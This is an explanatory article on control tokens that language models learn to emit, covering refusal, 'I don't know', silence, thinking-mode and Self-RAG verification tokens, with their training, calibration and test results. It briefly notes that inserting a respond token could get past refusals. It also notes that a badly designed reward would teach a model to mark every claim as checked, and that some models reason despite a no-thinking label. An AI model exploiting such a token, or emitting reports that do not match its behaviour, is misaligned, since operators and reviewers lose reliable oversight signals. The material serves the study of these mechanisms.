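# Learned control tokens for deciding, verifying and stopping in language model outputs

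## What a control token is and how a model learns to emit one

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, software picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. Most tokens are there for someone to read, but control tokens mark an act by the model. They are a small fixed set of symbols that the model learns to emit and that software or a reader can act on. In recent years, researchers have trained models to emit control tokens for acts that matter to anyone supervising them, such as tokens marking that the model will decline a question, has checked a claim or has finished reasoning.

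Three questions about these tokens are easy to confuse: whether the model emits the token, whether what the token means is true, and whether the token helps anyone oversee the model. A model could print a "checked" mark after every sentence without checking anything. The mark could also be true every time but not improve oversight because nobody reads the log it is in.

### Probabilities, and the marks that chat models already use

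The probabilities start out as raw scores, or logits, one per vocabulary entry. To turn logits into probabilities the model raises *e* to each of them and divides by the total:

p(i) = e^z(i) / (e^z(1) + e^z(2) + …)

If two tokens have logits 2 and 1, and we ignore the rest of the vocabulary, their probabilities are e²/(e² + e¹) ≈ 7.39/10.11 ≈ 0.73 and e¹/(e² + e¹) ≈ 2.72/10.11 ≈ 0.27. Only the gap between the logits matters, so logits of 12 and 11 would give the same probabilities.

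A model processes a chat as one long sequence of tokens, with special markers showing who is speaking and where each message ends, according to Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates*. Hugging Face calls all of these markers "control tokens", a wider sense than the one used here. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines special tokens as vocabulary entries that carry structure and have no linguistic content.

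Some special tokens already do a little of what a control token does. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have seven special tokens, including one that marks the end of the response and one that marks a call to an outside tool. The software running the model should stop generating at either one. DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese open model, writes its reasoning between a start-of-thinking token and an end-of-thinking token. The parser in *DeepSeek-V4 Encoding*, part of vLLM, a program for running models, splits the output at the end-of-thinking token to separate the reasoning from the answer.

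In DiffusionGemma, a Google model, an operator turns on reasoning with a token in the system instruction. If the operator leaves the token out, the model still emits the markers for a reasoning section, with nothing between them (*DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, 2026). The markers show where reasoning would go, so their presence doesn't mean that the model reasoned.

### Three roles, and some things that look similar

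A control token can be a trigger for software, a prefix that shapes the text after it, and a report about the model. For example, if a model opens every response with either "refuse" or "respond", software can act on that token before the rest of the response exists, perhaps by sending the question to a person. The token also stays in the text, so everything the model writes afterwards depends on it. And a reader can take "refuse" to mean that the model is about to decline. These two are decision tokens, which mark whether or how the model will respond. A verification token is a claim that a statement or answer is right or that the model has checked it, and a stopping token ends a message, a stretch of reasoning or a search.

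A line of probability theory separates two of these roles. For a prompt x, a token c and a continuation y,

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

The first factor is how likely the model is to emit the token, and the second is what the model does once the token is present. Training can change one while barely changing the other.

Operators or software, rather than the model, add many special tokens. According to DeepSeek, an operator adds DeepSeek-V4's "action" token after the user's message, and the model then outputs a word such as "Search" or "Answer". The token is a very short instruction, and the word the model outputs in response is its decision. The learned continue-thinking token is also an instruction, which software inserts to make a model reason for longer.

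Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small chat model, and trained only the numbers that represent those words, with the original parameters frozen. Each training prompt used a new word to ask for a certain kind of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong, and was paired with a response of that kind written by a stronger model. Across seven such words, putting the word in a prompt closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's default behaviour and the training examples, though the word for long answers closed only 36%.

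More surprisingly, the model could often describe these words without being trained to do so. Hewitt and colleagues tested the descriptions by putting them in the prompt in place of the words and measuring whether the behaviour followed. The longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average. Some of the synonyms were strange. For a word that produced one-sentence answers, the model offered "lack", and asking for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. English speakers would be unlikely to guess this, so a model's description of a word can change the model's behaviour without helping people understand the word. These words are still not control tokens, because the model can read them but its output covers only the old vocabulary, so it can never emit one.

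Pause tokens give a model more computation before it answers. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, computes one vector per layer for each token it has read, so after K tokens it has K vectors per layer from which to predict the next token. In *Think Before You Speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) appended M copies of a dummy token to the input, which gave the model K + M vectors per layer, and discarded whatever the model predicted before the last copy. With pauses in both pretraining (the long first phase of training on general text) and fine-tuning, a model with one billion parameters improved on eight of nine tasks. Its exact-match score on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, rose by 18%, while its score on school maths problems rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. With pauses in fine-tuning only, the gains were inconsistent and performance on some tasks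 got worse. The researchers fixed the number of pauses for each task and inserted them, so a pause gives no information about the model.

Ordinary words are the hardest case to separate from control tokens. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) used larger models to classify each reasoning step that two small reasoning models produced on competition maths. More than 90% of the steps that opened with "Wait" were reflection, which makes the word more reliable than some purpose-built marks. But nobody gave "Wait" a fixed meaning, and it can also appear in a sentence about waiting for a bus, so software that searches for it will sometimes mistake ordinary uses for reflection.

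A word can work as a control token even if its meaning has nothing to do with the task. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) studies base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. One of them, Olmo-3-7B, solved 42% of a set of maths problems. When the researchers started each of its responses with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", it solved 78%, against 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. This was probably because "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the training data. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a training mix of ten billion tokens and retrained. Responses beginning with "Chicken" solved 2.4% of the problems after training on the unedited mix and 37.2% after training on the edited one, compared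 with 38.3% for "Okay".

So a control token used as a prefix works by association, and its designer can choose any symbol. Even a token spelled "checked" has no connection to checking until training creates one.

### The training recipe

A trainer first adds the control token to the vocabulary as a special token, which guarantees that software never splits it into pieces, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. The model then needs a row for the token in its embedding table, which holds one list of numbers for each token. For the pause token of Goyal and colleagues, this added only 1,024 numbers to a model with a billion. To emit the token as well as read it, the model also needs a row on the output side, from which it computes the token's logit. Some models use the same table for input and output. The new row can begin as a copy of the row for a neutral existing word.

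Next the trainer builds labelled sequences. For refusal tokens, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, put a refuse token in front of each training response that declined and a respond token in front of each of the others. Then comes supervised fine-tuning, further training in which the model imitates example outputs. If y₁ is the control token and y₂ to yₙ are the tokens of the response to prompt x, training minimises the cross-entropy

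L = −[ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

Each term penalizes the model for giving the right token a low probability. If the two tokens from the earlier example, with logits 2 and 1, are "refuse" and "respond", their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. The first term is then −ln 0.73 = 0.31 when the right label is "refuse" and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 when it is "respond". In the second case, the next update raises the logit of "respond" and lowers that of "refuse", each in proportion to the error of 0.73.

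The first term teaches the model when to emit the token. The later terms, all conditioned on y₁, teach it what sort of text follows. Related methods leave out some of these terms. Goyal and colleagues dropped the terms for predicting pause tokens because they wanted the delay and didn't need the model to produce pauses by itself. Neologism learning puts the new word in x, so the word is never a target.

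Over many examples, the loss is lowest when the model's probability for a label equals the label's actual frequency. If 73% of the prompts in a group that the model does not distinguish carry the label "refuse", the best probability to give that token is 0.73. The probability of a control token may therefore be readable as a degree of confidence, but this reasoning covers only prompts like those in training.

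A trainer can then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For a verification token, the score might be high when the token agrees with an answer key and low when it does not. If the scoring rule rewards the token regardless of the answer, the model will learn to mark everything as checked.

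The experiments of Wang and colleagues suggest which factor this stage changes. After reinforcement learning on maths, the probability of the effective opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B, and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B, a second base model with its own effective opening. Beyond the first two positions, the models before and after training made similar predictions when given the same text. Reinforcement learning had therefore mostly taught the models to emit the cue, and they could already do most of what follows it. This finding covers ordinary opening words, in maths, in two models, and a symbol that is new to the model could behave differently. A new symbol starts with almost no probability, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. That may be why Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, could not get a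 model to emit their tokens by prompting alone or by reinforcement learning alone, and trained on labelled examples instead.

### Where the labels come from

The formula is the same for every control token, but tokens differ in who decides whether y₁ should be "refuse" or "respond", and this determines what the token can mean.

The cheapest source of labels is a stronger model, which reads the training examples and adds the labels. Self-RAG, a system whose tokens mark whether a source supports a claim, got its labels this way. The method works for anything a trainer can describe in a prompt. But the smaller model learns to predict the stronger model's labels, including the mistaken ones. Those labels are also based only on the text, so the stronger model can judge whether an answer looks sound but has no direct way to detect whether the smaller model was guessing.

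A trainer can base the token's labels on facts by running the model on questions with an answer key and marking each of its answers right or wrong. Sometimes a date can replace the answer key. For one of their datasets, Jain and colleagues generated questions from news articles and decided whether the model should answer or refuse by whether the article came from before or after the end of the model's training data. This method is limited because most of what people ask a model has no answer key. The right and wrong labels also apply only to the model that gave the answers, and they go out of date after enough further training because the model will get different questions right.

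An answer key doesn't help in training a token meant to report on the model itself. Cui and colleagues wanted their model to state its working answer, meaning the answer it would give if its reasoning stopped at that point. They took the model's reasoning traces (the text it writes before committing to an answer), cut each one after every step, added a sentence to the effect that time was up, and recorded what the model answered. Wherever the answer had changed, they inserted the new one into the full trace after an "answer" token and followed it with a "continue" or "stop" token. Traces that ended in a wrong answer stayed in the training set.

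That last choice makes sense because the label describes the answer the model would give, even if that answer is wrong. The answer a model gives when suddenly made to stop may not be quite the one it had in mind a moment earlier. Still, this is the only one of these sources that measures the model's own behaviour at the point where the token goes. It requires an extra generation for every step of every trace.

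### Thresholds, calibration and AUROC

If software samples at random from the probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, the model refuses in about 73 of 100 attempts at the same question. With a threshold T, the software instead emits "refuse" if that token's probability is above T, and "respond" otherwise. The model then refuses at T = 0.5 and answers at T = 0.8, so an operator can change the outcome by editing T in a settings file, without changing the model. Equivalently, the logit for "refuse" must exceed the logit for "respond" by more than ln(T/(1 − T)), which is 0 for T = 0.5 and 1.39 for T = 0.8. Here the difference is 1. Adding a constant to the "refuse" logit therefore has the same effect as moving the threshold.

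Jain and colleagues used this rule to adjust refusals without retraining. Lowering T raises both the share of improper questions that the model refuses (the true positive rate) and the share of proper questions that it refuses (the false positive rate). An operator can choose a point on that trade-off by setting T, but improving the trade-off itself requires a better model.

Calibration measures how closely the underlying probabilities, read as the model's confidence, match how often it is right. A model that gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.8 is calibrated at that level if 80 of them are right, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if 60 are. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which groups cases by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

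AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. The name refers to the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. Suppose a detector of wrong answers gives three wrong answers error scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two right answers scores of 0.6 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

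A model can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. Halving all five scores changes the calibration but leaves the AUROC at 0.83, because the order is the same. A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.7 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. An operator who wants T = 0.8 to mean "80% sure" needs good calibration, while a high AUROC is what matters for sending only the most doubtful tenth of answers to a person.

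### Four degrees of learning

"The model learned the token" can mean four things, and papers do not always make clear which.

At a minimum, the model must emit the control token in the right format, because software depends on it. For example, vLLM's parser for DeepSeek-V4 stops with an error if the end-of-thinking token is missing from an output that should contain reasoning.

Learning when to emit the token is harder than learning its format. A model that emits a verification token after every sentence gets the format right, but the token carries no information. The token is useful only if it appears more often after claims that the model checked, or that are correct, than after other claims. AUROC directly measures how well the token separates the two groups.

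A control token may not be accurate on unfamiliar tasks. A model that learned to mark its errors in arithmetic might have learned signs of doubt that also apply to contract law, or it might have learned only that long multiplications tend to go wrong. Jain and colleagues found a similar failure in refusals. When they trained a model to decline questions about events too recent for it, without including similar questions that it should answer, its refusal rate on ordinary trivia questions rose from about 0% to about 15%.

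Finally, the model may follow a token that it didn't write itself. Forcing tests this by inserting the token where the model would have written something else and checking whether the model then acts accordingly. After training Qwen3-8B on their tokens, Cui and colleagues swapped "continue" for "stop" and vice versa. On competition maths problems, the model followed a forced "stop" every time but a forced "continue" only about 31% of the time, and it never changed its answer when it did continue.

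A model can respond to a control token that it almost never emits. After Wang and colleagues removed "okay" from the training mix, the probability that Olmo-3-7B would produce the word after the usual full stop and blank line fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. When the researchers inserted the word there themselves, the model went on to reason just as before.

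## Deciding whether and how to respond

Researchers have trained decision tokens for at least four choices about how to respond: whether to decline a request the model could carry out, indicate that it lacks the knowledge to answer, stay silent in a group conversation, or reason at length before answering a hard question. These choices can look alike from outside. Self-RAG adds a choice about whether to look something up first.

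Suppose a company has put an assistant in its group chat, and Priya writes, "Sam, what will our shares be worth after the merger, and should I buy some before the news comes out?" She asked Sam, so perhaps the assistant should stay silent. It also may not know the terms of the merger. If someone has posted them, it can work out a price, but that takes several steps of arithmetic, so it would help to reason first. Even if it gets the price right, it should decline to help Priya trade on inside information. If the assistant posts nothing, her employer can't tell whether it left the question to Sam, lacked the facts, objected to the trade or was still calculating the price. Separate tokens could distinguish these cases, provided each is accurate.

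### Declining

In December 2024, Jain and colleagues published a method in which every response opens with either a refuse token or a respond token. They trained Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, on general chat data plus about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 contrast examples, which resemble requests the model should refuse but deserve an answer. They tested it on 1,000 prompts that it should refuse and 379 that it should answer.

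Training with the tokens helped even without the threshold T. The model wrongly refused 13.3% of the 379 answerable prompts, down from 18.2%, and its F1 score rose from 0.918 to 0.940. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, here the share of refusals that were warranted, and recall, the share of prompts warranting refusal that the model refused.) The model also became a little more consistent, making the same choice in all five attempts for 87% of prompts, compared with 81% without the tokens. Jain and colleagues suspect that the size of the benefit depends on the model and the training settings.

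With a single refuse token, a model starts its response the same way whether it is refusing to help with a crime or refusing to report today's news, although the first request is harmful and the second asks for information the model lacks. Jain and colleagues therefore also trained five category tokens, based on the categories in CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should turn down. The categories are unsafe requests, unsupported requests (which the model has no means to carry out), incomplete requests, indeterminate questions (which have no settled answer) and "humanizing" requests (which treat the model as a person, for example by asking for its opinion).

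Each category can have its own threshold. The model was weakest on humanizing and indeterminate requests, so the researchers lowered T to 0.1 for those two tokens only. Refusals rose from 85.2% to 90.1% on humanizing requests and from 85.6% to 93.6% on indeterminate ones, while wrongful refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. Applying T = 0.1 to the single refuse token raised wrongful refusals much more, from 13.3% to 22.8%.

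In a second experiment, on questions about dated events, the model still refused about 35% of the questions it should have answered, however high the researchers set the threshold T. They attribute this to refusals that the model learns from the general chat data. Such a model can still refuse even when an operator stops it from emitting the refuse token.

Jain and colleagues themselves caution that a token does not guarantee the matching text. A second model judged each response on the main test:

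| Token emitted | Judged a refusal | Judged an answer | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1,019 | 29 | 2.8% |
| Respond | 46 | 277 | 14.2% |

So the respond token was the less reliable of the two. Many of the 29 answers that followed a refuse token were responses to humanizing requests. When asked for its personal opinion on climate change, for example, the model said it had no opinions and then summarized the science, which the judge counted as an answer. The judge was also biased toward counting responses as answers. The researchers checked 150 of its verdicts by hand and disagreed with 13. In 12 of those, the judge had counted a qualified response as an answer when the rubric treats it as a refusal. Some of the 29 mismatches may therefore be the judge's mistakes, but this bias can't explain the 46 refusals that followed a respond token.

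The token's probability is a less reliable guide than the token itself. Jain and colleagues compared predicted refusal rates with how often the model actually refused, and found an expected calibration error of 0.27, an average gap of 27 percentage points. Dividing the logits by 2 before converting them to probabilities pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle (logits of 2 and 1 then give 0.62 and 0.38 instead of 0.73 and 0.27). This reduced the error to 0.23, but T = 0.8 would still not mean 80% certainty.

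The category tokens also may not reliably show why a model refused. When the researchers suppressed one category's token, refusals in that category fell and the others hardly changed, except that the model kept refusing humanizing requests. Many of these asked for stock tips, which a model can refuse because it has no current prices, because it can't see the customer's portfolio, or because financial advice is risky. A model could likewise be right to refuse Priya's question but emit the token for the wrong reason.

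Anyone who can insert the respond token at the start of a response might use it to get past refusals. Jain and colleagues say that API users should have no access to the token.

### Admitting ignorance

The refuse token's labels depend on what a training response looks like, and usually nobody checks whether the model knew the answer. In *I Don't Know* (December 2024), Cohen, Dobler and colleagues instead took their labels from the model's own mistakes. They added an "I don't know" (IDK) token and continued the model's pretraining on ordinary text, without labelled questions.

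In ordinary pretraining, the target at each position is the token that really comes next, the gold token. Cohen and colleagues kept that target whenever it was already the model's top guess. When the top guess was wrong, they moved a share λ of the target to the IDK token:

L = −[ (1 − λ) · log p(gold) + λ · log p(IDK) ]

λ = Π · (1 − p(gold) / p(top guess))

Π caps λ and is set at ½. Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of", and the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.5 and "France" 0.2. Then λ = ½ × (1 − 0.2/0.5) = 0.3, so training pulls the model towards 70% "France" and 30% IDK. If "France" had been the top guess, λ would be 0, and the loss would be the usual −log p(gold) plus a penalty, −log(1 − p(IDK)), for any probability assigned to the IDK token.

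With a cap of ½, the IDK token's share of the target is never larger than the gold token's, but the IDK token can still become the model's top choice. Across many sentences that the model can't tell apart, the gold token changes while the IDK token stays the same, so the IDK token accumulates probability from all of them.

The researchers trained Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on a billion tokens and then gave it factual sentences to complete. Precision here means the share of attempted answers that are right, and recall means the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, precision rose from 52.0% to 72.5% and recall stayed at 52.0%, so the model dropped only wrong answers. On three sets of simple facts, precision rose by 17 to 26 percentage points and recall fell by 1.5 to 7.5 points.

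The results were different on PopQA, another set of factual questions. Precision more than doubled, from 35.5% to 78.1%, but recall fell from 35.5% to 20.5%. Out of 100 questions, the original model got about 35 right and 65 wrong, while the retrained one got about 20 right and 6 wrong and left 74 unanswered. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. But the model lost 42% of its right answers, which is more than the "only a small loss of encoded knowledge" described in the abstract.

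It's also unclear how much of this needs a token. Cohen and colleagues compared their method with a version of semantic entropy that sampled several answers from the unmodified model and accepted one only if more than half agreed in meaning. On TriviaQA, this reached 68.5% precision and 52.5% recall, close to the IDK token's results, and on the three sets of simple facts it came within two points of the token on both measures. The token was clearly ahead only on PopQA, with 78.1% precision against 68.7% at the same recall. Its other advantage is that it needs only one attempt per question.

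The larger problem is that the IDK token doesn't always indicate a lack of knowledge, because its label depends on whether the model's top guess was the next word of some text. Dozens of words could follow "She ordered a", so a wrong guess there doesn't show ignorance. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may make no sense for some words and suggest restricting it to names and similar items. When they tested the model on summarizing documents, they had the software ignore the token because it was so likely to appear somewhere in a longer text. Their results therefore support using it for short factual answers, but provide little evidence about whether it could mark a doubtful sentence in a report.

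Training was fragile too. Without the cap and the penalty, the model learned to predict IDK almost everywhere. Even with both safeguards, two models with only 70 and 160 million parameters failed to train properly. They gave the new token a starting probability so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss and the updates enormous. At its worst point, the 160-million-parameter model got none of its predictions right.

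### Staying silent

In a group conversation, it is sometimes better for an assistant to say nothing, even when it knows the answer and has no reason to withhold it. In *When2Speak* (May 2026), Nama, Mendi and colleagues trained models to decide after each message whether to speak. OpenAI models wrote 16,000 conversations, each between an assistant and two to six people, based on questions from Yahoo Answers. The silence token, a greater-than sign, marked each point where the script had the assistant say nothing. A "missed" turn below is therefore one where the scriptwriting model had the assistant speak, and people in a real conversation might disagree with that choice.

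The researchers made two versions of the data. In the full dialogue version, the model had to produce either the silence token or the assistant's actual words. In the token-only version, a single speak token replaced everything the assistant said. On full dialogue, the four fine-tuned models missed 74 to 79% of the turns on which they should have spoken, and spoke on less than 1% of the turns on which they should have been silent. On the token-only task, models from the same families missed about half. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are typical:

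| Llama-3.1-8B | Missed turns | Wrongful interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, choosing a token | 12.8% | 73.1% |
| Fine-tuned on full dialogue | 76.8% | 0.7% |
| Fine-tuned on tokens only | 52.1% | 4.4% |
| Tokens only, then reinforcement learning | 18.6% | 22.7% |

Nama and colleagues built the token-only version because they expected that varied replies, scattered among many silent turns, would push a model towards silence. This may explain why the same decision is harder when the model also has to write the reply. They did not test the explanation separately, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose a model gives silence a probability of 0.4 and speaking 0.6, and that it could open its reply in ten equally likely ways. Each opening word then has a probability of 0.06, so software that picks the likeliest token will choose silence, although the model put most of its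 probability on speaking. With a single speak token, that token has the full 0.6 and the software chooses it. If this is the cause, software could fix much of the problem without retraining by comparing the silence token's probability with a threshold, regardless of how the rest is divided.

Even with a speak token, a model can usually be right by staying silent, because silence is the correct choice on 87% of turns. Two models, with one and three billion parameters, learned to always stay silent. Larger size helped the other models little, and the best fine-tuned model, with 70 billion parameters, still missed 48.8% of the turns on which it should have spoken.

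Nama and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on the eight-billion-parameter model. The model gained a point for a right choice and lost one for a wrong choice, with an extra penalty for interrupting and a bonus for recognizing what kind of help was needed. They also had to make half of each training batch turns that called for speech, because with ordinary batches the model stopped speaking again. Missed turns dropped to 18.6%, but interruptions rose. In 100 turns, 13 of which call for a contribution, the fine-tuned model speaks up at about six of those 13 and interrupts at four others. After reinforcement learning, it speaks up at between ten and eleven and interrupts at about twenty. Most of its contributions are now unwanted, so the training seems to have made the model more likely to speak rather than better at judging when to.

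Choosing once per message is also easier than choosing during live conversation. In *Beyond Words*, Liao, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on video, sound and text to choose between silence, a brief reaction and a full reply. It recognized 66% of the moments that called for a full reply in isolated clips, but only 33% in continuous video.

Full-duplex speech models, which listen and talk at the same time, must continuously decide whether to speak. Two of them, Moshi and PersonaPlex, produce a text token every 80 milliseconds, using padding tokens when they have no text to output. In *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (September 2026), Peng, Nuchged and colleagues tested what makes such models speak up. They wrote 40 monologues and varied one utterance in each, having the speaker ask the model a question, state a falsehood, announce something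 dangerous or say something neutral. They also shortened the pauses between words, except where they deliberately inserted a silence.

PersonaPlex began to speak within four seconds in 10% of trials after a neutral sentence, 7% after a false statement, 34% after a question and 83% after 1.5 seconds of silence. Moshi spoke less often overall, but its pattern was similar, at 7% after a neutral sentence, 8% after a false statement, 15% after a question and 12% after the silence.

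A model might become more likely to correct the speaker without starting to speak, so Peng and colleagues also measured the probability of any token other than padding. Compared with a neutral sentence, a question raised this probability by 0.13 in Moshi and 0.07 in PersonaPlex over the next two seconds, and a silence raised it by 0.06 and 0.30. A false statement lowered it slightly in both. Asking the models at the start to interrupt if the speaker said anything wrong made almost no difference. The one exception to the general pattern was that Moshi spoke in 21% of trials when a silence followed the false statement, compared with 12% when a silence followed a neutral sentence.

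Even when a model replied, it often didn't address the problem. When the speaker stopped for ten seconds after a false claim, PersonaPlex replied 98% of the time, but only 15% of its replies questioned the claim. After the speaker announced something dangerous, 7% of its replies contained a warning. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the models fail to notice the problem or notice it and carry on. In either case, a monitor can infer from a padding token that the model isn't talking, but not that there is nothing to correct.

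### Thinking before answering

Long reasoning is slow and expensive, and easy questions don't need it. In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (May 2025) trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters to start each response with either a "think" token or a "short" token. They first used supervised fine-tuning, pairing every question with both a long response after the think token and a short one after the short token. This teaches the model what kind of response follows each token, but doesn't train it to favor either one.

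Reinforcement learning supplied the preference. A correct short response earned 1 point, a correct long one 1 − γ, and a wrong response of either kind −1, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the price of thinking. If the model is right with probability s in short mode and l in long mode, its expected rewards are 2s − 1 and (2 − γ)l − 1. Answering briefly pays when

s > (1 − γ/2) · l

With γ = 0.2 and l = 0.9, the model should skip long reasoning if it has more than an 81% chance of being right without it. So the think token reflects how much long reasoning would help this particular model. It doesn't measure difficulty as such, because a problem the model fails in both modes earns −1 either way.

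The mode token needed a separate weight in training. Fang and colleagues started from GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a question and makes the tokens of the above-average ones more likely. Ordinary GRPO averages the training signal over all the tokens in a response, so the mode token gets a weight of 1/501 when 500 tokens follow it and 1/10,001 when 10,000 do. Training therefore changes the probability of the short token about twenty times as fast as that of the think token. When the researchers used ordinary GRPO, the number of long responses fell below ten within 120 training steps, and the model chose the short mode for both hard and easy questions.

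Their remedy was to separate the two parts. With L₀ for the training signal on the mode token and L₁ to L_T for the signals on the T tokens after it, each response contributes

α · L₀ + (1/T) · (L₁ + … + L_T)

With α set to 1/1000, the mode token has half the weight it has under ordinary GRPO in the 500-token response and ten times the weight in the 10,000-token one. The important change is that the weight no longer depends on length. A larger α makes the model learn to choose a mode faster, but at α = 0.5 it tended to send a question to long mode because its short answers were still poor, before further training could improve them.

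Here is how the result compared with the original model, which always reasons at length:

| Test | Accuracy, always thinking | Accuracy, Thinkless | Questions given long reasoning | Average tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (hard competition maths) | 28.0% | 27.3% | 100% | 18,063 → 7,099 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 86.1% | 81.8% | 52% | 5,675 → 2,555 |
| Minerva Algebra | 95.8% | 94.6% | 26% | 3,029 → 1,144 |
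| GSM8K (school word problems) | 83.5% | 84.2% | 13% | 1,919 → 624 |

The model chooses to think more often on harder tests. The headline claim that Thinkless cuts long reasoning by 50 to 90% applies to the three easier tests, with a loss of more than four points on MATH-500. On AIME the model always chose to think, so the saving there came entirely from shorter reasoning, which the reward also encourages.

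Fang and colleagues also tried a router, a separate model that assesses each question and sends it to either a long-reasoning or a short-answering model. On GSM8K the router did better than Thinkless, with 85.9% accuracy and long reasoning on only 2% of questions. On AIME it sent fewer than half of the problems to long reasoning, and accuracy fell to 16.7%. They argue that a router lacks the information to predict which questions are hard for the other model. That seems right for AIME. However, reinforcement learning had also trained Thinkless's answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the token.

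Xu, Xie and colleagues (February 2026) later confirmed the basic finding on other models in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*. They retrained Thinkless, a rival called AdaptThink and their own method from the same fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. Before reinforcement learning, the model with 1.5 billion parameters skipped long reasoning on 42% of MATH-500 problems and 54% of AIME 2024 problems, which is close to choosing at random. After Thinkless training, the figures were 71% and 3%, so reinforcement learning had taught the model when to use the tokens it had learned to emit by imitation.

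Xu and colleagues identify a further flaw in rewarding short answers. Take a question on which every sampled response is correct, half of them short with a reward of 1 and half long with a reward of 0.8. The average is 0.9, so training makes the long responses less likely although they are right. Their method leaves correct long responses alone and gives correct short ones a small bonus. It also gives the mode token extra weight, as Thinkless does. Averaged over three maths tests, the results for the model with seven billion parameters, compared with always thinking, were:

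| Method | Change in accuracy | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Thinkless | −0.5 points | −41.6% |
| AdaptThink | 0.0 points | −39.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | +3.6 points | −43.9% |

Xu and colleagues ran the comparison in which their own method did best, so its lead needs independent confirmation. The near tie between the two older methods is easier to believe.

All these figures depend on the assumption that the text after a mode token matches the mode, which isn't always true. Xu and colleagues define their no-thinking mode as an empty reasoning section followed by the answer, yet their smaller no-thinking model averaged 10,751 tokens per problem on AIME 2024. At that length, the answer itself very probably contains reasoning.

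In *Thinking Inertia* (October 2026), Lei, Lin and colleagues directly measured whether the text matches the label in six widely used models. They studied switches and instructions that users set, not tokens that a model chooses. A second model checked for explicit steps of inference before the final answer, and it agreed with human annotators 98.8% of the time. With its thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Visible reasoning was least common on yes-or-no questions. Strict instructions to give only the answer worked about 40% of the time on open-ended questions, and they lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

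## Marking a claim as supported by evidence

A decision token describes the text that follows it, so readers can check it against that text. A verification token often describes something outside the output, such as a web page, a test run or a fact about the world. In those cases, readers can't tell from the output alone whether the token is accurate.

### Three meanings of "verified"

If an assistant writes "The museum closes at six on Sundays" and marks it "verified", the mark could mean that the assistant checked the claim, that a particular source supports it, or that it is true.

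Each of these can hold without the other two. The assistant might open the museum's website, which correctly lists five o'clock, and copy the Saturday time by mistake. It checked, but its sentence is false and the source doesn't support it. Or the assistant might write "six" from memory without looking anything up. If the website also lists six but is out of date, the source supports the sentence, but the sentence is false and unchecked. If the website lists five but the museum extended its hours to six last week, the sentence is true, but the assistant didn't check it and the source doesn't support it.

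A wrong source can also mislead an assistant, however carefully it reads the page. If the assistant opens the outdated page and copies "six" correctly, it has carried out a check and the page supports its sentence, but a visitor who arrives at half past five will find the doors locked.

### How Self-RAG works

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means fetching documents related to a question and adding them to the model's input. Ordinary RAG systems fetch a fixed number of passages whether or not the question needs them, and the model may not stick to what it was shown. In *Self-RAG* (October 2023), Asai, Wu and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 to emit four kinds of token that deal with these problems:

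| Token | What it marks | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Whether the next sentence needs a document | Yes, no, continue with the current passage |
| Relevance | Whether a passage helps with the request | Relevant, irrelevant |
| Support | Whether the passage backs up the sentence | Fully, partially, not at all |
| Usefulness | Whether the response is helpful | 1 to 5 |

The support token rates only how well a sentence matches a passage. The usefulness token rates the whole answer, like the tokens covered in the next section. Its definition explicitly excludes factual accuracy, so a fluent false answer can earn a 5.

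GPT-4 supplied between about 4,000 and 19,000 labels for each type of token. The researchers checked 20 labels of each type by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on 95% of the retrieval and relevance labels, 90% of the support labels and 80% of the usefulness labels.

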